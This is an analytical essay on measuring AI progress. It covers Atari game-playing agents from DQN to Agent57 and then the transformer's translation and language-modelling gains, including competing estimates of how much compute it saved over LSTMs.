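In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues used such a planner to generate training data. For most games, the planner simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 300 steps before each move. It played each game 800 times from start to finish, which took a few days per game on a multicore computer. The researchers then trained a network with DQN's design to predict the planner's move from the last four frames. Once trained, the network could play in real time from the screen alone.

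The network trained on the planner's moves beat the 2013 DQN on six of the seven games and scored 19 points to DQN's 20 on Pong. In a refined version, the partly trained network played some of the games while the planner supplied the move it would have made on each screen. This gave the network practice at situations its own mistakes led to. The refined version scored 13,189 on Q*bert, compared with DQN's 1,952, and 2,701 on Seaquest, compared with 1,705.

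So the same network design did better when it imitated a strong player than when it learned from the score. This suggests that reward-driven training left much of the network's potential unused in 2013. But the teacher was a machine with privileged information, very different from a collection of human games, and the comparison leaves out the large amount of computing the planner used. The result also depended on what the network imitated. When Guo and colleagues trained it to reproduce the planner's value for each action instead of its chosen move, it scored lower than DQN on five of the seven games.

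The network trained to copy the planner also reproduced its weaknesses. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large bonus for bringing six divers to the surface. Collecting them takes longer than the planner could look ahead, so neither the planner nor the network ever pursued the bonus.

### From DQN to Agent57

Atari scores kept rising after 2015, but a growing share of the improvement came from longer training. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared published results on 57 games. The largest training runs grew from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase in about five years. Ninety billion frames is more than 47 years of play. Faster hardware and parallel simulation made this practical. DQN took 9.5 days to process its 200 million frames, while MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, processed 20 billion in 12 hours.

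The record for the median normalised score doubled about every 12 months when programs could use any number of frames, and about every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more experience, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per frame. He cautions that these rates are uncertain because few results set records.

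These rates allow a rough check on the size of DQN's first advance. On the seven games of 2013, the median normalised score rose from 16% to 53%, or about 1.7 doublings. At the later rates, that would have taken 20 months without a limit on frames, or a little over three years with one. It actually took about 17 months. By this measure, DQN was between a few months and two years ahead of the pace that followed. Seven games are a small sample, though, and the mean would give a larger figure than the median. The later trend also can't replace the missing earlier one, since DQN may itself have started the faster progress.

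Dorner also measured sample efficiency, meaning how few frames a program needs to reach a given score. On Atari, it doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. With DQN's median score as the target, it doubled every 11 months. On simulated movement tasks, such as making a virtual figure walk, the average doubling time was 11 months for programs that received exact positions and five months for those that received only images. The five-month figure is less reliable because it comes from a benchmark that had existed only since 2018.

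Sample efficiency on Atari games hardly improved in 2016, then improved rapidly in 2017 after researchers began to estimate the whole range of possible future rewards instead of just the average. The best result for all 57 games dated from 2018 and still stood when Dorner collected his data. Some gains came simply from making efficiency a goal. Researchers made one 2017 program more than ten times as efficient with little data by changing its settings, mainly so that it learned more often from each stored frame.

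The trend has other weaknesses. Dorner read the numbers off published training curves and couldn't rerun the programs. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that researchers were testing their Atari programs in increasingly different ways, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Because Dorner's series starts with DQN, it can't be used to tell whether sample efficiency was improving more slowly before.

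DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) presented a program that outperformed the human benchmark on all 57 games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, attributes this to a controller that adjusted how the program learned in different games. Agent57 needed an enormous amount of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored about 2,800 on the game Asterix after a billion frames and 763,000 after 90 billion. A successor, MEME, reached 862,000 after only 200 million frames, the same amount of play that DQN had used.

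### What DQN could not do

DQN did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores an underground temple and has to make a long series of precise moves before scoring any points. DQN explored by occasionally pressing buttons at random, which almost never produces such a series. Without a reward, Q-learning has no value to pass back to earlier moves. DQN did second worst on Private Eye, where rewards are also rare.

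Human play helped with both games. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, saved positions from games people had played and started their program's practice from them. The program therefore began closer to the rewards, and it did substantially better than previous learning methods. It still learned from reward, but people had already done the exploring it could not do itself.

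DQN also did not transfer what it learned from one game to another. Each of the 49 games had its own network, trained separately, and only the network design, learning procedure and settings stayed the same. Descriptions of a single program that mastered dozens of games can therefore be misleading. A person who has played Pong already knows what a ball and a paddle do when they first see Breakout, but DQN had to learn this from scratch.

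## Translation and language-modelling records before and after the transformer

AlexNet and DQN became famous for beating earlier programs by wide margins. The transformer has had larger effects than either, but it set most of its 2017 records by narrow margins. It first competed with the recurrent networks then established in machine translation, and developers of language models adopted it over the next few years.

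### From recurrence to self-attention

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and at each step it computes a new state from the old one and the next word:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The state has to hold everything from earlier in the sentence that the network will need later. In a simple recurrent network, this information fades because every step transforms the state again. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces the problem with a separate memory c. In its standard form, the memory changes as follows:

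cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ.

Here c̃ₜ is the new content, and fₜ and iₜ are "gates" between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. When fₜ is close to 1 and iₜ is close to 0, the memory passes to the next step almost unchanged.

Self-attention lets each word draw on any other word directly. In "The bottles that stood on the shelf were empty", an LSTM has to carry the plural of "bottles" through six steps to reach "were", while self-attention connects the two words in one. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define the operation as

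Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V.

The network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these lists for the whole sentence. Multiplying one word's query by every word's key gives scores for how relevant each word is to the first. The network divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, so that they don't grow too large when keys are long. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the word's new representation is the weighted average of the values. The transformer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. With a single head, it scored 0.9 points lower on the developers' translation tests.

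Parts of this design already existed. Recurrent translation networks used attention to refer back to the original sentence, and the ByteNet and ConvS2S systems had replaced recurrence with convolutions. Vaswani and colleagues believed theirs was the first translation network to rely on self-attention alone.

The transformer suited graphics processors, which are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. A recurrent network can't process the tenth word of a sentence until it has finished the ninth, so much of the processor may sit idle. A transformer can process all the positions together during training, because the correct translation is already known and a mask hides the later words from each position. It still writes translations one word at a time after training.

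Self-attention also needs less arithmetic than recurrence for short texts. The work in one layer grows with n²·d for self-attention and n·d² for recurrence, where n is the number of words and d is the length of each word's representation. For a 30-word sentence and d = 512, self-attention needs about 1/17 as much arithmetic, ignoring constant factors. The advantage disappears once the text reaches 512 words.

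### The translation results of 2017

The test used news articles from 2014 and scored translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. The table compares the transformer with the strongest earlier systems. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks, which usually improves the score but multiplies the computation needed.

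| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (September 2016) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Mixture of experts (January 2017) | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S (May 2017) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
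| Transformer, base (June 2017) | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big (June 2017) | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

GNMT was Google's LSTM system, with eight layers to process the source sentence and eight to produce the translation. The mixture of experts used only some parts of its network for each word.

On English to German, the big transformer beat the best single network by 2.4 points and the best ensemble by 2.0. On English to French, the margins were 1.2 and 0.5. The French result is less certain because the paper gives the score as 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. At 41.0, the transformer would still have beaten the best single network, but two ensembles would have scored higher.

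The savings in compute were much larger than the gains in score, though not in every comparison. On German, the big transformer used slightly more compute than the mixture of experts. But the base version beat every earlier German result with about a sixth as much compute as the mixture of experts and a twenty-third as much as the best ensemble. On French, the big transformer used a fifth as much compute as the best single network and about a fiftieth as much as the best ensemble. The base version scored below all the earlier French systems.

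These FLOP figures measure processor time. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of processors and an estimate of each processor's speed, which for the big transformer was 3.5 days on eight processors at 9.5 trillion operations a second each. This method counts time that processors spend waiting, so some of the saving over recurrent networks probably came from keeping the hardware busy. That saves money for anyone paying for the processors, but the difference in actual arithmetic may have been smaller.

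Parallel training also made it easy to add hardware. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes training a big transformer on 16 machines in 85 minutes and reports an English-to-German BLEU score of 29.3.

### Two months or twenty-two years ahead

The test set dates from 2014, but the comparison in *Attention Is All You Need* has no German result from before September 2016. In that comparison, only two single networks set successive records before the transformer: GNMT, with 24.6, and the mixture of experts, with 26.03 four months later. At that rate of 4.3 points a year, the transformer's 2.4-point gain would have taken between six and seven months. It took five, so the transformer was less than two months ahead of trend.

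If ensembles count, the record rose only from 26.30 in September 2016 to 26.36 in May 2017, or 0.09 points a year. At that rate, the transformer's two-point gain would have taken more than 22 years.

| Series | Prior gain per year | Transformer's gain | Time ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, single networks | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2 months |
| German, ensembles | 0.09 | 2.0 | 22.6 years |
| French, single networks | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1 month |
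| French, ensembles | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 months |

The 22-year figure depends on two ensembles having almost the same score. If the ConvS2S ensemble had scored half a point higher, the figure would be less than two years. The French series covers a slightly longer period, starting in June 2016 with a deep recurrent network that scored 39.2 alone and 40.4 as an ensemble, and both of its estimates are under half a year. The transformer was probably a few months ahead on translation scores, but a year of results is too little to rule out a larger lead.

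BLEU is also a crude measure for differences this small. A good translation scores poorly if it uses different words from the reference, and dropping a "not" reverses the meaning but may remove only a few matches. The score also depends on how researchers prepare the text before counting matches. Under SacreBLEU, a standardised scoring program, the 2018 transformer's German score fell from 29.3 to 28.6 and its French score from 43.2 to 41.4. The 1.8-point drop in French is larger than the 2017 transformer's lead over the best single network.

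### Language-modelling loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Researchers often report the perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has been a standard test for language models since 2016. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) lists a perplexity of 35.8 for a convolutional network from 2016 and 18.9 for a transformer from 2018. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) gives 48.7, published in 2017, as the best known result for an LSTM, and reports 45.7 for an LSTM trained for the study.

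Perplexity therefore almost halved between 2016 and 2018. We can't apply the years-ahead formula to this apparent jump, because the formula needs a prior rate of progress and these results don't provide one, since the 2017 LSTM did worse than the 2016 convolutional network. The list also omits a better LSTM from 2018, which *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) refers to, so the transformer's lead over the best recurrent network was smaller than the gap between 48.7 and 18.9.

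The later rate of progress can serve as a rough substitute, as it did for DQN, but it depends on which models are included. The loss fell by 0.64 between the 2016 and 2018 networks. A year later, the Compressive Transformer, trained only on WikiText-103, reduced perplexity to 17.1. At that rate, the 2018 transformer was about four and a half years ahead of trend. Another 2019 model reached 10.7 after training on 170 gigabytes of other text, and at that rate the 2018 transformer was almost a year behind. The second comparison may be unfair because the extra text could have included some of the test articles.

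Differences in testing add more uncertainty. A transformer reads a window of fixed length, while a recurrent network can carry its state through the whole text. *Megatron-LM* (2019) explains that testers therefore move the window along in overlapping steps and score only the last words in each window. The size of the overlap affects how much context the model has for each prediction.

Some researchers who expect gradual progress argue that the trend in the best LSTM results up to 2016 changed slope by less than a factor of two when transformers arrived. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compiled the largest dataset for checking this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. Their statistical model predicts loss from a network's size, the amount of training text and the year of publication. They estimate that the compute needed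 to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Ho and colleagues also allowed the rate to change at the start of a chosen year. Progress was much faster after the change when they chose 2017, but the difference was usually slight for other years between 2016 and 2020. They find no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warn that their test has too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one, and their data are sparse before 2017. The claim of a slope change below two is therefore plausible but unproven, and the 2017 result counts against it. The test also differs slightly from the claim, which concerns the loss itself. Loss can fall faster simply because developers spend more on compute, and Ho and colleagues show a sharp rise in training compute around 2018 and 2019.

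"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" attributes 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to the larger network and about 21% to better algorithms. This suggests much of the apparent jump on the benchmarks came from scale. But the model behind this split assumes algorithms improve at a constant rate, so it would spread any sudden gain from the transformer over the surrounding years. A separate analysis in the paper allows for such a gain and estimates it as equal to nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

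### Five years from the paper to ChatGPT

The transformer's largest effects came well after its publication in June 2017. OpenAI released GPT a year later, using only the half of the transformer that generates text. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then trained it briefly on particular tasks. Google's BERT followed in October 2018. It was trained to fill in missing words, and soon held the records on many tests of reading comprehension.

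GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, almost three years after the transformer paper. It could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the paper.

The transformer does not account for all the progress in those years. GPT and BERT also relied on pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled text, and ChatGPT relied on human ratings of its answers. Developers also used far more compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that by 2024 training a leading model took about 10^25 FLOP, more than 400,000 times what the big transformer had used in 2017.

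### What the 2017 records could not show

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, and the 2017 tests were small by later standards. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can even be more efficient at small scales. As late as 2023, *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* still treated a 2018 LSTM as the model to beat on smaller datasets. A fair comparison at 10^19 FLOP could therefore give a poor idea of the difference at 10^25 FLOP.

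The benchmarks also measured only a few abilities. A translation score can't show whether a network could learn to write computer programs or answer questions. A language model's loss covers more kinds of text, but nobody in 2017 knew which abilities would appear at which loss, so even a steady fall in loss could bring surprising abilities.

Vaswani and colleagues also tested the transformer on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, and the result was an early sign that it was useful beyond translation. With little tuning and only 40,000 training sentences, it scored 91.3, ahead of several specialised parsers. It did not set a record, because a recurrent parser had scored 91.7 in one version and 93.3 in another.

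The size of the translation gain also did not set the transformer apart. The mixture of experts had improved on GNMT's German score by 1.4 points in January 2017, and the transformer added a further 2.4 five months later. The base model's short training time was a better clue, since the model beat every earlier German system after only 12 hours of training on eight processors.

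## How much compute the transformer saved

The base transformer's short training time shows that it saved compute. Researchers express the estimated saving as a compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM, which is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to perform equally well.

Ho and colleagues estimated this gain statistically from published results, while Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers themselves to compare them. The two studies disagree about large models. They also seem to disagree about small models, but that is probably due to a misattributed number.

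### A scaling law fitted to published models

Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text isn't fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly.

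The researchers then added time to the formula. They assumed that better methods make each weight and each token more useful every year, at a constant percentage rate:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is a model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b determine how quickly the two terms shrink each year. This version leaves out E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. The team tried about 90 variants of the formula and tested each on results they had held back. Their preferred variant, fitted to about 231 models, explained around 91% of the variation in the held-back results. The estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months comes from this variant.

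To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues split the models into 103 transformers and 127 others, mostly recurrent networks. In their formula, they multiplied every transformer's predicted loss by the same factor. The best-fitting factor made that loss 4.6% lower than for another network of the same size, data and date.

They then calculated how much smaller a transformer and its dataset could be before the transformer lost this advantage. In the fitted formula, loss falls by only about 5% for each tenfold increase in compute, so matching even a 4.6% advantage takes much more compute. They estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

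The yearly trend compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from better methods over the nine years to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's 7.2-fold saving is about a fifth of that gain, or nearly two years of progress. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about one year and three and a half years, both well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

However, these years are calculated from the average rate of improvement over the whole period, most of which came after the transformer. If methods improved more slowly before 2017, the same gain would equal more years of the prior trend. When Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to the non-transformer networks alone, the central estimate was a doubling of efficiency every 8.8 months, but the confidence interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. The data are therefore too noisy to show whether methods were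 improving without the transformer, or how fast.

### What a steady yearly trend hides

The formula gives the transformer the same percentage advantage at every size, so its estimated compute-equivalent gain hardly changes with scale, rising only from 6.6 for a model trained with 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 for one trained with 10^25. If the true advantage grows with compute, the extra improvement is most likely counted as part of the yearly trend, because developers used more compute almost every year.

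Ho and colleagues also tested formulas whose exponents could change over time. These predicted the held-back results nearly as well, explaining between 88% and 91% of the variation. The published results therefore don't show whether methods were improving steadily at every scale or getting better at using large amounts of compute. The researchers acknowledge that their 22,000-fold figure neglects the second possibility, and point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near that large.

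Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. But some have better methods than others, and developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

Suppose one company has much better methods than its rival. It can take the lead with a modest amount of data and has little reason to use more, while the rival trains on a huge dataset to catch up. Someone who sees only the dataset sizes and losses would conclude that extra data hardly helps. A statistical model fitted to such results would then overestimate how much of the improvement over the years came from better methods. The bias is reversed if the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets. Data will then look more useful than it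 is, and the model will underestimate progress in methods.

Whitfill has some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimated progress. Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent for data, β, of around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly trend divided by this exponent, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Taken literally, that would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

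Whitfill also ran simulations in which methods improved by 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when developers with better methods tended to use less data, and 16.5% when they tended to use more. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume, but the simulations show that the bias could be large in either direction.

Whitfill's objection concerns the yearly rate, but it also affects the estimate for the transformer, because Ho and colleagues used the same exponents to convert a 4.6% lower loss into compute. If the exponents are too small, they understate the effect of extra compute and therefore overstate how much compute the transformer saved. The best remedy, as Whitfill says, is an experiment in which researchers choose the methods and the amounts of compute themselves.

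### Training LSTMs and transformers side by side

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, published such an experiment in November 2025 and have since revised it. They trained three kinds of network on the same collection of web pages:

| Network | Weights | k | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 1.6–20.5 million | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 1.6–29 million | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 1.6–29 million | 86.2 | 0.093 |

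The LSTM follows a strong recipe from 2017, just before the transformer. The Modern Transformer includes refinements that developers have adopted since then. The Retro Transformer reverses four of those refinements, including a change to how the network represents word order, to approximate the original design. The researchers trained each network on 40 tokens per weight and tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) separately for each kind of network.

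They then found the lowest loss that each kind of network reached at each level of compute. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law,

L − 1.9 = k · C^(−s),

where C is the training compute. A larger s means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. The last two columns of the table give the fitted values.

The Modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above it. Models at both losses are still very poor. Even at the lower loss, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely tokens.

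Little of the gain came from the later refinements. The Modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but when the researchers tested the four refinements one at a time and multiplied the results, they got 3.55. Removing one modern part from a network designed around it can do more damage than going back to a complete older design, so estimates that multiply the gains from separate inventions are likely to be too high.

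### How the gain grows

A tenfold increase in compute lowers the part of the transformer's loss above 1.9 by 19%, and the same part of the LSTM's loss by 14%. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times as much compute to get the same 19% reduction.

The fitted curves give a general formula for the gain. Let k₁ and s₁ be the LSTM's values and k₂ and s₂ the transformer's. The two networks have the same loss when

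k₁ · C₁^(−s₁) = k₂ · C₂^(−s₂).

Solving for the LSTM's compute C₁ and dividing by the transformer's compute C₂ gives

gain = C₁/C₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/s₁) · C₂^(s₂/s₁ − 1).

The exponents are 0.093 and 0.067, so the last factor is C₂ to the power 0.39, and each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the last factor would be 1 and the gain would be the same at every scale.

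For example, a Modern Transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP has a loss 2.80 above the irreducible level (86.2 × (10^16)^(−0.093)). The LSTM's curve reaches the same loss at about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, so the transformer's gain in compute is a factor of 15. The table repeats the calculation for larger amounts of compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above 1.9 | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
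|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 1.83 | 9.1 × 10^19 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 1.19 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 0.78 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3,200 |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiments. The largest transformer training run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, estimated with the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The other rows are extrapolations based on both curves continuing unchanged.

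Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of leading models in 2017 and 352 at their scale in 2023. They estimated that leading models used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025 and that this had grown 4.2-fold a year, which implies about 2 × 10^18 FLOP in 2017 and 10^22 in 2023.

The 352 is much lower than the last row of the table, mainly because it seems to describe transformers as developers trained them before 2022. In a 2020 study of scaling laws, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Later work showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much extra compute the earlier advice requires, and at 10^22 FLOP it gives a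 factor of about 3.4. The Retro Transformer's curve gives a gain of about 1,300 over the LSTM at that scale. Dividing by 3.4 leaves about 380, close to the published 352.

The gain from correcting this mistake also depended on scale. It was small at the scale of Kaplan's experiments but increased as training runs grew. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the compute needed for the leading models of their time by a factor of two to four.

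### Where the 60-fold estimate comes from

Ho and colleagues first estimated a 7.2-fold gain from the switch to the transformer. The revised, published version of their paper gives 9.6, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Gundlach and colleagues, however, attribute a 60-fold gain to Ho and colleagues, and so present their own small-scale result as much lower than earlier work.

Both versions do quote a similar number from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. The 60 probably came from this, although Gundlach and colleagues don't explain it. But the 61-fold figure measures three years of progress on a different task, with an early recurrent system as the baseline.

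| Estimate | What it compares | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Transformers with all other networks | 10^22 | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Transformers with all other networks | 10^25 | 7.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, published version | Transformers with all other networks | 10^25 | 9.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiment | Modern Transformer with LSTM | about 10^15 | 7.9 |
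| Gundlach and colleagues, experiment | Modern Transformer with LSTM | about 3 × 10^16 | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolation | Early transformer with LSTM | about 2 × 10^18 | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolation | Early transformer with LSTM | about 10^22 | 352 |

With the correct figure, the small-scale experiments no longer contradict Ho and colleagues. But 7.2 and 7.9 are close partly by coincidence, because they apply to amounts of compute that differ by a factor of about ten billion. At 10^22 FLOP, where both studies give an estimate, Gundlach and colleagues' 352 is more than ten times 28.2, the upper end of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval.

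Each study has a weakness that could explain much of this gap. Ho and colleagues' formula can't represent a gain that grows quickly with scale, so it may underestimate the transformer's advantage in large models. Gundlach and colleagues allow for such growth, but they extend their curves to about fifty thousand times the compute of their largest run.

An estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter falls between the two but doesn't resolve the disagreement. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) gives a 10- to 50-fold gain for the transformer at large scale. He contrasts this with a combined 3.5-fold gain from three refinements that help at any scale, which his team at the University of Chicago measured on a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 165 million weights. The transformer range comes from a review of earlier research, and the team didn't train any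 recurrent networks to check it.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The power laws fit the measured points closely, and the confidence intervals for the exponents are at most ±0.001. A different experiment might have produced different curves, which is a larger source of uncertainty.

Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction and recalculated the total gain from all the improvements they consider. Without that change, the total is 3,360 at 2023 compute in the revised version, down from 6,930 in the original. If the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP and only become steeper or flatter, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficient k stays the same instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is harsher than necessary because it also changes the losses in the range the researchers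 measured. Even so, a moderate error in the exponents could change the estimated total tenfold.

The LSTM's curve is the more doubtful of the two. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The 2017 recipe used dropout, which helps when a network sees the same small dataset many times. In their experiments, turning it off reduced a small LSTM's total loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, getting the same improvement by scaling would take about eight times the compute, which matches the transformer's measured advantage at the easier threshold. If other settings from 2017 are also wrong for large datasets, the true gap could be much smaller.

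The LSTM also had only one layer. This was a reasonable choice, because two layers did worse at every size tested, and earlier research had found the same for networks of about ten million weights. But Google's LSTM translation system of 2016 had eight layers in each half. More layers would probably help a very large LSTM, and if so, the single-layer curve exaggerates how far LSTMs fall behind.

The 29-fold gain may itself involve some extrapolation, because the LSTM's curve reaches a loss of 2.5 at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, while the largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOP by the six-operations rule.

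The experiment could also have understated the gap because all the networks trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues, citing Kaplan's study, note that transformers may handle long passages better than recurrent networks do, so a test on passages of more than a thousand tokens might show a bigger advantage. Later language models work with far longer passages than that.

Research on other tasks gives mixed support. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2021 study of models trained on speech also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. But a 2022 study found almost no difference between how transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids improved with more data.

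The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But they used networks of under 30 million weights, so the size of that advantage in today's models is still very uncertain. Some economists and forecasters treat scale dependence as settled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, credits Gundlach and colleagues with showing "conclusively" that progress in algorithms favoured large scales. I think that is too strong for experiments on such small networks.

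### The choice of baseline

If some gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined series of mixture-of-experts transformers that get more compute every year but always use the same method.

The models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because each new model is larger and the transformer's advantage increases with size. Someone who used LSTMs as the baseline would therefore report rapid progress in methods even though nobody had invented anything new in those years.

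*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that much of the eight-month halving time in Ho and colleagues' study is an artefact of this kind. In its example, the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A method like Ho and colleagues' would then record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, although the only algorithmic change was the original switch to the transformer. The post's author, who admits to being no expert in the subject, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, add up to less than a factor of ten.

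The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study supports this argument by breaking down the gains up to 2023. The switch to the transformer and the better balance of model size and training data together accounted for a factor of 2,700 out of a total of 6,930, or 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This share depends on the same uncertain extrapolation as the totals. The total varied enormously in the sensitivity tests, but these two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

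The estimated saving depends on the level of performance chosen as well as the older method used for comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu measured accuracy in image recognition as the share of pictures a program identifies correctly on its first guess. They found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. Progress measured at a single level, such as the AlexNet level that Hernandez and Brown used, can therefore be a poor guide to progress at other levels.

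Data that would resolve the question is hard to find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier leading ones with less compute, but the earlier models' compute did not span enough orders of magnitude to test whether the gains depended on scale.

### A sudden invention with gradual effects

Gundlach and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that algorithmic progress consists of a few large transitions separated by years of small improvements. Each individual refinement they tested gave less than a fourfold gain, and most gave much less. The transformer gave a larger gain, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists reasoning models as an improvement of similar size, at least on some benchmarks.

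This account convincingly dates the important ideas, but performance didn't necessarily jump at the same times. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM in the smallest comparison, and may have needed hundreds of times less for large models. Developers who switched in 2017 could not get the larger reductions until they had the computers to train larger models. Those later reductions would appear in the records as a change in slope.

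The extrapolations are consistent with a substantial jump at the start. On a logarithmic scale, the 77-fold gain at 2017 compute is three quarters of the 352-fold gain. It would equal more than four years of progress at Ho and colleagues' average rate. If most of the measured progress in other years came from scale, the underlying rate was slower and the jump would equal even more years.

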